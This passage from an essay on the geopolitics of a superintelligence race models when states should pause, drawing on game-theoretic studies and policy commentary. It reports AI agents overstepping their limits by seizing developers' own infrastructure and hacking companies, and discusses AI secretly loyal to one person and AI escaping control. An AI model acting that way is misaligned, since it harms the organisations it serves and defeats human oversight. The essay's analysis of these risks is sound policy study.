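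*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the same research, explains how superintelligence differs from the bomb. A warhead endangers the state that owns it because of how an enemy might respond, and deterrence depends on that danger. An uncontrolled superintelligence could ruin its owner even without an enemy. It could also have every ability its designers hoped for and still pursue the wrong goal, whereas a warhead that works as designed does what its owner intended.

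The contrast with earlier weapons is not quite as sharp as it seems, because some of them could also harm the country that used them. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, which would have harmed everyone. A large nuclear war might also darken the sky enough to cause famine in the country that started it. A contagious pathogen is perhaps a closer comparison to AI than a bomb is, because it can spread back to the country that released it. But an AI outside human control could plan around efforts to contain it, which a pathogen cannot do.

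Governments often neglect public harms because whoever causes them bears only a fraction of the damage. A country that burns coal, for example, suffers only a small part of the resulting warming. Losing control of a superintelligence could be different, because the builder might lose everything, no matter how many others did too. Self-interest would then be enough to make the builder careful, but not as careful as other countries would like, because a selfish government gives no weight to their losses.

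The AI incidents of 2026 fit this pattern on a small scale. Trager (2026) notes in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race") that OpenAI's agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure before they attacked Hugging Face. He adds that agents from other developers, including the Chinese company Tencent, have hacked their own companies, outside businesses or governments.

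An army's own AI could harm it in the same way. The countries leading a military AI race would have the most systems with embedded AI, and the British politician Lord Hunt warns in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that they could endanger their own security by losing control of those systems.

### Better dead than Red

The slogan "Better dead than Red" seems to contradict the claim that governments put survival first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the double-digit risk that such thinking might justify with a standard from the Manhattan Project. When J. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, Compton said three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large. Katzke and Futerman recount that Compton later said it would be "better to accept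 the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

But an official can tolerate a 10% risk of extinction without agreeing with the slogan. If defeat is otherwise certain, the official only has to think defeat is more than a tenth as bad as extinction, and many people who would rather be Red than dead might think that.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a winner-takes-all race in which mutual destruction no longer deters states because they consider losing sovereignty worse. Some leaders may well feel this way. But an uncontrolled superintelligence would end a nation's sovereignty as surely as a foreign conqueror would, so even a leader who valued independence above life would have no reason to want that outcome and some reason to make it less likely. This preference explains why a government might risk losing control of AI, which is a serious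 problem for a treaty, but rival states would still share an interest in keeping AI under human control.

### Rulers with little to lose

A ruler's interests can differ from the state's. Political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for leaders who expect to lose office and take a risk that would be foolish for anyone with more to lose. A deposed autocrat may face prison or execution whatever happens to the country, so a small chance of victory can look better to him than a defeat that leaves the country safe. An elderly ruler might also want AI to advance quickly in the hope that it would produce medicines in time to extend his own life.

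Subordinates have sometimes stopped a ruler in this position. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining infrastructure, and Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked with other officials and officers to obstruct the order. Perfectly obedient machines would not have obstructed it. The first premise is that power requires obedient instruments. Imperfect obedience does hinder a competent ruler, but it can also save a country when its ruler becomes desperate.

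### People who want it to happen

A few groups may want a catastrophe. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. People have already tried something similar with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it achieved nothing.

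Appeals to self-interest will not work on a group that seeks disaster. But almost any government would want to keep dangerous models away from such groups, which gives governments another shared interest.

Other people would welcome AI successors. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it and should not resist. Rendall and colleagues cite an article by Morgan Luck on why domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Most of these people imagine a benevolent or admirable successor, so they too would presumably object to an AI that covered the planet in data centres for no good reason. They are also more likely to work in AI laboratories than in government, although the decision about whether to keep AI under human control may be made in a laboratory.

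These exceptions could matter even if they are few, because one careless developer might be enough to cause a loss of control. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those projects could afford to train a leading model today.

### Governments that see no danger

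The most important exception at present is probably a government that thinks the risk is near zero. Trump said in September 2026 that critics of AI were raising things that "would never happen", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile commentary in Common Dreams. A government that believes this can agree that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster, but see no reason to make sacrifices to prevent something it does not expect.

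Unlike a cult's view, the government's view is about facts, so evidence could change it. But beliefs about the risk may not come from a neutral reading of the evidence. Officials who have promised to win a race have a motive to think it is safe.

### Whose control?

The term "human control" doesn't specify which humans. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. An AI that obeys a dictator is under human control, but his subjects may have less control over their lives than before.

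Dictators now depend on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can leak documents. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn that this would change if AI aligned with a dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state. A loyal automated army and bureaucracy would not disobey or leak. A would-be autocrat therefore has an unusually strong interest in solving one half of the control problem, making AI obey him.

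Authoritarian governments may have more to fear from disobedient AI than democracies do. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian regimes less secure in the long run, despite their powers of surveillance. AI agents could break the law or act seditiously, and borders would do little to keep them out. The regimes would also face more unemployed and disaffected citizens as machines replaced workers. A regime afraid of these citizens would be tempted to hand more policing to AI, which might make the threat from disobedient AI worse.

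A democracy faces a different problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence could dominate their own country as well as others, and that a coup would become much easier. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, questions how Congress could oversee an agency with such a system, or how courts could enforce rulings against that agency. The longer paper argues that, like a soldier who should refuse an illegal order, the system would need constitutional or moral principles that took precedence over its operators' instructions.

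So a democracy might want an AI that sometimes disobeys its president. If a treaty defined control as obedience to the government, such a refusal would count as a failure of control. It would probably be wiser to define control as people's continued ability to correct the system through lawful procedures. But an authoritarian government might not accept the word "lawful", or might accept it and then write laws that suit itself.

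The interest that rival states share is therefore limited to preventing an AI that nobody controls. It does not extend to preventing oppression or war, since a government can use obedient AI to oppress its citizens without endangering itself, and an obedient military AI is more useful in a war than a disobedient one. Washington and Beijing could fully comply with an agreement on loss of control while each built AI to defeat the other.

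### When obedience makes misuse easier

Efforts to prevent loss of control could make oppression and war more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligning AI with human goals tends to reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI but increase the risk of catastrophe from misuse. A tyrant cannot carry out a long plan with an AI that keeps pursuing its own goals. Alignment makes the AI predictable and useful to everyone, including tyrants.

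Whether alignment leads to misuse depends largely on what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the alignment target, the group whose goals the AI is supposed to share. If the target is the leadership of one party, nothing in the AI's goals limits how badly it may treat everybody else. If the target includes everyone whose interests count morally, no one is left out to become a victim. Alignment therefore does not necessarily lead to misuse, and they reject the idea of a strict dilemma. They instead describe a trade-off whose severity depends on the techniques and on who holds them.

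In practice, the techniques can train or steer a model toward almost any behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common, whatever that is. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model, and its developers acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power, and it can also do the opposite. Researchers also try to make AI "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction from outside, but this lets someone who seizes the controls redirect it.

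Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI shares its target's current goals and may become misaligned when they change, while a dynamically aligned AI adapts to the changes. Dynamic alignment protects better against loss of control, but a dictator would also need it for a long campaign whose aims shifted. A power-seeking government would presumably want dynamic alignment.

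They admit that their conclusion is speculative and that they examined only a few techniques. They also identify measures that should reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. Training a model to resist manipulative inputs makes it harder to turn the model against its purpose. Slowing a race, requiring outside experts to assess models before release, and making developers liable for harm would all help against both risks.

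Unfortunately, a power-seeking government is likely to prefer research that makes AI more obedient, which increases its power, to outside assessment and a slower pace, which restrict it. Rendall and colleagues say that every state has an incentive to share solutions to the alignment problem because no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence. That is true if alignment only prevents loss of control. But a state that helps a rival align its military AI may also face better weapons as a result, so it would probably want to share only methods that prevent escape without improving performance much. It isn't clear how many such methods exist.

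### Is there one national interest?

Companies, armed forces and politicians make a state's decisions, and they have different things to gain and lose, so the state is not the single actor with a single interest assumed so far.

A company can lose no more than everything it owns, however much damage it does. Bayer notes that a corporation might accept a small risk of human extinction for a high chance of immediate profit. Its executives would die with everyone else, though, and some AI executives are worried. Common Dreams recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". In July, more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies had asked the US government to work with other states on tools that could slow AI development if necessary, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf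 zur Superintelligenz*.

Yet Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying for a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information, and stood to gain from confrontation themselves, exaggerated a foreign threat. Both accounts can be true, even of the same company. A firm that slowed down alone would lose customers, investors and staff to its competitors, so it may sincerely want a rule that binds every firm while lobbying for whatever helps it in the race.

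Armed forces value obedience more than most institutions do, but competition could lead them to give up control. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a military might hand decisions to AI in small steps, each justified by the time or money it saves. Eventually, the country would be unable to defend itself without the AI, even though no officer had decided to give up control.

A government also has to worry about AI that obeys someone else in the same country. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers use an unreleased model to gather power for themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that developers could make an AI secretly loyal to one person, and that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. To a head of government,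 an AI that secretly obeys a company's chief executive may look almost as bad as one that obeys nobody. Governments therefore have a reason to inspect their own companies even without foreign rivals.

Elections shorten leaders' time horizons further. If the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 1% a year, the risk is about 4% over a four-year term and about 33% over forty years. A president who thinks only about the current term considers only the 4% risk, while the drawbacks of restraint are immediate. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* reported in February 2026 that American technology giants were expected to invest some $650 billion in AI that year, and that the White House had little interest in rules that might slow a boom on which so much of the economy depended. Leaders who face no elections can in principle take a longer view, but they also need growth, and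 some expect to be overthrown if it fails.

Nearly everyone in a country would lose if AI escaped human control, so preventing that can reasonably be called a national interest. But the country's decision-makers may give it much less weight than the country as a whole would.

### States that cannot win

The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). That leaves about 5% for everyone else. Most governments therefore have no realistic chance of building superintelligence first. They would share the harm if the winner lost control of it, and otherwise they would be at the winner's mercy.

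States that aren't leading the AI race could back one that is. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron has to win the race, keep control of what it builds, avoid a devastating war with its rival, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist. If a government gives its patron a 60% chance of winning, a 90% chance of keeping control, an 80% chance of avoiding war, and an 80% chance of respecting its sovereignty, with each chance conditional on the steps before it, the wager succeeds about 35% of the time. A more optimistic government would get a higher figure, but it would still have to multiply four probabilities together.

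Forethought, a research organisation, has a more hopeful proposal. It regards a pause as a stopgap, because somebody will eventually build superintelligence. Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no leading AI programme, could instead demand that the United States design its superintelligence to refuse to crush them. If the United States has no wish to conquer anyone, it would give up little by agreeing, since it could still become as rich as it liked. People in weaker countries could be rich and free too.

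The guarantee would be only as reliable as the methods for controlling AI. Engineers would have to build a system that reliably refused certain orders from its own government, and other countries would need some way to check that nobody had retrained it. Without that check, the allies would be back to trusting their patron. In the years before anyone knew whether the methods worked, they would also share the risk of losing control of AI with everyone else.

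Interests vary among the countries outside the race. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands profit from the race by selling chips or chipmaking equipment to the competitors. Their position in the supply chain also gives them influence that most countries lack. Countries with large markets have some influence too. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and European Union members to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies submit to safety tests and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

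These governments have the least to lose from restraint, but they have not yet used much of this influence. Dozens of them signed a non-binding declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Mint attributed this partly to a fear of missing out. Lord Hunt wrote that week that nations were desperately competing for investment from the AI companies.

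## When does fear of losing control make restraint the better choice?

The two states that could win an AI race fear losing control of AI, but they also hope to win and fear defeat. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied by pointing to China. About four weeks before the call, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. The think tank argued that if only the United States stopped, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

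If the danger of losing control is great enough, a state whose rival has stopped racing would rather stop too. The race is then a stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma this reply assumes, in which a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does. A few simple models show roughly how great the danger must be for that to happen.

### How much danger is enough?

Suppose a government is certain that its rival has stopped. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, which counts as 0. If the government builds it alone, it gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not. Let p be the probability that it loses control. Building is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, and pausing is better when that is below 0, which happens when

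p > 1 / (1 + D/W)

A government that considers catastrophe as bad as victory is good should pause only if p is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if it considers catastrophe 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it considers it 99 times as bad. Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for igniting the atmosphere would imply a ratio of about 333,000. A ruler who hoped that superintelligence would let him live for centuries might put the ratio close to 1.

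Mutual restraint is stable above the threshold, but below it the race is a prisoner's dilemma, at least if defeat is as bad as victory is good. So if two governments both used a ratio of 9, the treaty they needed would depend on how high they thought the risk was. At 15% the treaty would mainly have to reassure them, while at 5% it would have to penalize cheating enough to deter it.

The harm from defeat does not appear in the formula, because a state cannot lose a race that its rival has left. So fear of defeat cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much a state has to trust its rival. If the rival builds, the chance of catastrophe is p whether or not the state builds too, and building at least gives the state a chance of winning.

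Suppose this chance is 50%, p is 20%, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, the government should pause when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will pause. If defeat is five times as bad, the government has to be 71% sure.

### What a state gains by cutting corners

In this simple version, a state either builds superintelligence or does not, and the danger is the same however quickly it builds. In a real race, a state might finish sooner by skipping safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models that choice, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Much of the later work is based on this model.

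Each team has a given ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of precaution. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the teams' "enmity", so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

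Suppose that abandoning all precautions improves a team's score by as much as moving from the lowest ability to the highest. If two teams at full enmity know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams have half as much enmity, both take full precautions and the chance falls to zero, even though they are still competing.

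If the two hostile teams know how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which in a close race is almost none. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that openness will calm a race, although a government can in principle learn that its rival is keeping a promise without learning how close that rival is to superintelligence.

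Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a disaster worse than a hated rival's victory. Their model therefore overstates how tempted a government would be to race if it thinks it could recover from defeat but not from extinction.

### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be worse than defeat. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and the result depends on five quantities:

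- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the front-runner is ahead of the laggard. At parity it is 0.
- W is the winner's advantage, which has a different meaning here from W above. It runs from 0 to 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of catastrophe relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. If C is 5, catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
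- σ is uncertainty about the technology. If it is low, even a small lead nearly settles the race.
- s is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

If both states race or both pause, the front-runner wins with probability P_win = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) and loses with probability P_lose = 1 − P_win. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the states are evenly matched, that raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

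Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each state. The front-runner should pause beside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] (1 − e^(−B)) P_lose − 1

and beside a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] (e^B − 1) P_lose − 1

The laggard's thresholds have the same form, with P_win in place of P_lose. A clear front-runner has a small P_lose and so a low threshold, because it would probably win anyway and has much less to gain by cutting corners than the laggard does.

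| Conditions | State | Pauses beside a pausing rival if C is at least | Pauses beside a racing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Either | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Parity, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Either | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Either | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Front-runner | Any cost | 1.35 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Laggard | 3.56 | 16.38 |

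In the first row, if C is below 1.59, each state races whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If C is between 1.59 and 8.86, each state wants to match the other, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. This is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. If C is above 8.86, each state pauses even if its rival races, and they call this world Safe Harmony.

In the Trust world, how much a state must trust its rival depends heavily on C. A state at parity should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too when C is 2, but 20% is enough when C is 5.

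The fourth world, Subversion, arises only if one state is ahead of the other. With Δ at 0.2, the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races whatever the front-runner does, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Both race if C is below 1.35, and both pause if it is above 3.56.

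A gap between the states can therefore make restraint easier or harder. If C is 4, two equal states still need to trust each other to pause, while a front-runner and a laggard would both pause without assurance. If C is 3, equal states could keep an agreement, but a laggard would break it. Promising the laggard a share of the winner's benefits could solve this by lowering W. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard's threshold falls from 3.56 to 2.19, and an agreement becomes stable when C is 3.

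More uncertainty also favours restraint, as the third row of the table shows. When neither state knows whether superintelligence is possible or how to build it, a state gains less by cutting corners. But that uncertainty will presumably shrink as superintelligence gets closer, so an agreement that looks attractive early may be harder to keep later.

### When the rival is already racing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result with a simpler model. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. If either accelerates, both face the same expected loss from the added danger.

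Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, and that a country has a 25% chance of being first if it keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2), or 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm from the added danger is below 2, and a stag hunt if it is above 2. Despite the report's title, its answer is that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what governments believe about the danger and the prize.

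If the rival accelerates, however, both countries will suffer the shared harm whatever the second country does. The second country therefore gains by accelerating too, no matter how great the harm is.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a much gloomier argument on this point. The first state to deploy AGI is the leader, and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V, building it costs I, a catastrophe causes each state a loss of D, and π is the probability that the AGI is safe. If the leader captures all of V, its expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect".

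Let V be 100, I be 10, D be 500 and π be 80%. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and the follower's is −100. Each state would rather lead, even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. If the catastrophe is twice as bad (D = 1,000), the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, but leading is still better by 70. A bigger catastrophe therefore deters neither state and only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of cases in which states deploy AGI at an expected loss.

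The comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys AGI, which is worth 0 to both. Since 0 is better than −30, a state that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. Tan accepts that the RAND result may describe the time before a race begins, but says his own model describes a race in progress, in which the rival accelerates by default. The two results are compatible, but they rest on different assumptions about whether the rival can still be persuaded to stop, and a payoff table can't show which assumption is right.

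Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in such a race. They see much less secrecy and control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on AI chips, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A government determined to win above all else would probably not do that. They also worry that China may feel compelled to race if enough people in Washington say it is already racing.

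One remedy in Tan's model is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. If that share were 45%, leading would be worth −66 in the example and following −64, so neither state would want to go first. Tan also proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AGI pay for the damage, but no court could collect from a superpower.

The models differ on whether pausing alone ever makes sense. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it does once C is high enough, because only the winner's precautions matter, and a state that pauses might still win and prevent a catastrophe. At parity, though, its chance of doing so against a racing rival is only 18%. In the other models, one state's caution doesn't make a racing rival any safer. In reality it could, since a rival under less pressure may take more care, but few governments would want to rely on that for their security.

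Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, because racing could start a great-power war, concentrate power at home, or let AI escape control. They say a state would not need to be certain that its rival would hold back, and that it would need less confidence the more it valued mutual restraint over a mutual race.

That is only partly right, because the payoff from holding back alone also matters. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. If holding back alone is instead worth −20, that threshold rises to 72%, even though the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race is still 9.

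How much trust a government needs before it holds back therefore depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race alongside the rival. If a mutual race would probably end in catastrophe, the difference is small and a little trust is enough. If a government thinks it would probably win the race, or at least survive it, but that holding back alone would leave it at its rival's mercy, the difference is large and it needs more trust. Two governments could agree that they were in a stag hunt and still disagree about whether they trusted each other enough to hold back.

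### Time to retaliate

So far we have assumed that each state chooses only once. In practice, governments can speed up or slow down AI development every year, and a government that sees its rival cheat can respond.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation stable, as long as the players care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last. If they do know, each will defect in the last round, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A race to AGI ends when AGI first arrives, but nobody knows when that will be. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round a fixed chance of producing AGI.

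They consider a strategy called the grim trigger, in which each country keeps to the baseline until the other accelerates and then accelerates for good. In the earlier example, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 2. If the expected loss from the danger is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when played once. Now suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and that both speeds bring in the same income until then. A country that cheats has the advantage for only one year before its rival responds, so it gains 10% of 2, or 0.2. It also takes on the full expected loss of 1, because both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives, and this leaves it worse off than if it had kept to the baseline.

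If the chance is 60% a year, however, the first year's advantage is worth 1.2, and cheating is again the better choice. The threat of retaliation works only if there is likely to be time to carry it out. It is weakest against a sudden breakthrough, which is also when there would be least time to make the AI safe. A country also can't retaliate against cheating it doesn't notice.

Income earned before AGI arrives can strengthen mutual restraint or make it unstable. Suppose each country chooses its speed once and keeps to it, and the expected loss from the danger is 3. Since that is more than 2, the game is a stag hunt when AGI arrives at once. But if there is a 10% chance of AGI each year, a country can expect nine years of income before it arrives. A country that earned just 0.12 more each year by accelerating alone would gain 1.08 in total, enough to outweigh the net loss of 1 from accelerating,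 so mutual restraint would no longer be stable. If careful development earned more, perhaps because customers preferred reliable products, the extra income would strengthen restraint instead. AI companies' current spending suggests that they expect faster development to earn more.

Repetition looks less helpful in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). Its model starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Destabilising new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each made the competition worse. Repeated rounds give states more chances to punish cheating, but also more chances to attack. Cooperation became possible when Root added a risk of misuse, misalignment or proliferation that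 accumulates over time.

### What the numbers rest on

No government has measured C, and the thresholds change considerably with the assumptions, so a figure such as 1.59 is not a real-world estimate.

One such assumption is the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, including an older one that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. None of these surveys included a question about how much riskier a race would be than a pause. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause removes the danger completely. If pausing left a 5% risk, racing would add only 10 percentage points, and a state would have less reason to hold back.

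The same number also determines a state's gain in speed, B = (1 − s)/σ, so a state that takes a smaller risk gets a smaller boost. If racing carries a 1% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for pausing beside a pausing rival at parity rises only from 1.59 to 3.76. In the simplest model, a 1% risk would justify a pause only if catastrophe were 99 times as bad as victory is good. The lower figure should not persuade a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, because it holds only if a state that takes hardly any risk also gains hardly any speed, but a state might get much faster by skipping tests that would have found nothing.

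The word "pause" is also misleading, because in this model it means slower and more careful development. When both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence and wins safely. The front-runner accepts a pause easily because it will probably be the winner.

The front-runner would give up much more under a moratorium that actually stopped development. Suppose that the moratorium left both states where they are now, that each valued this at half a safe victory, and that a state which broke it would certainly win. With W at 1, each state would keep to the moratorium only if C were at least 2.33. The front-runner in the last rows of the table, by contrast, would pause whatever the value of C. The laggard's threshold would fall from 3.56 to 2.33, because the moratorium would protect it from a race it expected to lose. A front-runner might therefore prefer an agreement on safety standards,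 while a laggard might prefer a complete stop.

This model, like Abraham and colleagues', also assumes that both states hold the same beliefs. Suppose instead that, at parity, one government puts C at 1 and the other puts it at 5. The first races whatever its rival does. The second would pause only if its rival did, so it races too. Making the second government more worried would not stop it from racing unless its C rose above 8.86, and neither would telling it that the first has good intentions. An agreement therefore depends on the first government becoming more worried.

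Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite a 2023 letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They also cite a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. But the main American measures they cite date from the Biden administration. Nor does any of this show that fear is growing faster than the expected prize. Since C is relative to the value of winning, a government that came to fear catastrophe twice as much but also to value winning twice as much would have the same C as before.

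Other simplifications mostly make restraint look easier than it is. With more than two states, more might defect. Elections and lobbying can also push a government away from what is best for the country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that the race may not stop at the first superintelligence. The loser might build its own, and then the winner's precautions would not be enough to protect everyone. But a state may have options between racing and pausing, such as continuing while spending much more on safety, and these could be easier to agree on.

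### Racing for a safety margin

Some people want their own country to win the AI race because they are afraid of losing control of AI. They expect someone will build superintelligence eventually and think their side would be more careful.

Tan's model shows how powerful this belief can be. With the earlier numbers, a state that thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% still expects −30 from leading, but it now expects −150 from following instead of −100, because the rival's AGI is more likely to cause the catastrophe. Tan calls the extra reason to lead, here 50, the "saviour premium". It equals D times the difference between the two chances of safety, so it grows with the size of the catastrophe. A government that worries more about catastrophe than its rival does, and is sure of its own competence, has the strongest reason to hurry. If both governments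 think they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more practical version of the case in June 2024. As Rendall and colleagues describe it, he wanted the United States to compete fiercely because a healthy lead would give it "room to maneuver". If the work became dangerous, the country could use part of its lead to make AI safe. It could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei's case for a large lead for democracies rests on the same idea.

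The models support this argument. Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams know each other's ability, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. In Roussel and colleagues' example, a front-runner facing a racing laggard should pause if C is at least 1.35, whereas a state at parity should pause only if C is at least 8.86. If C is 2 and the front-runner pauses while the laggard races, the laggard wins 38% of the time and then has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the overall risk is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. Even a state that cannot trust its rival at all may therefore make everyone safer by slowing down once it is well ahead.

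To use a lead for safety work, a country must first get well ahead of its rival and then be willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would happen. A race leaves less time for safety research, takes money and people away from it, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. Much of the lead could be gone before either country could use it.

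They also object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would neither attack before the United States finished nor refuse its terms afterwards. If China did refuse, Washington would have to disarm it or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. He reasonably feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly could also produce an American dictator. He also assumed that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

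Katzke and Futerman think the United States may be unable to keep its lead safely. If China can steal American research, the lead will shrink. If it cannot, it may see the American project as a threat to its existence and attack the data centres before the project is finished. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but the race would then have to be very close, and the United States would have no spare time to use on safety.

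This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a long American lead. It is less of a problem for someone who wants only a few months' margin, since a small lead might not provoke an attack. But a few months might not be enough, because nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe. A government with a three-month lead would also have to decide to stop while its rival was still working, and it might put off that decision.

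In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed, that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think advanced AI might reduce the misperceptions and miscalculations that lead to war. A government would get that benefit only from AI it could control and believe, so the argument gives it no reason to take a greater risk of losing control.

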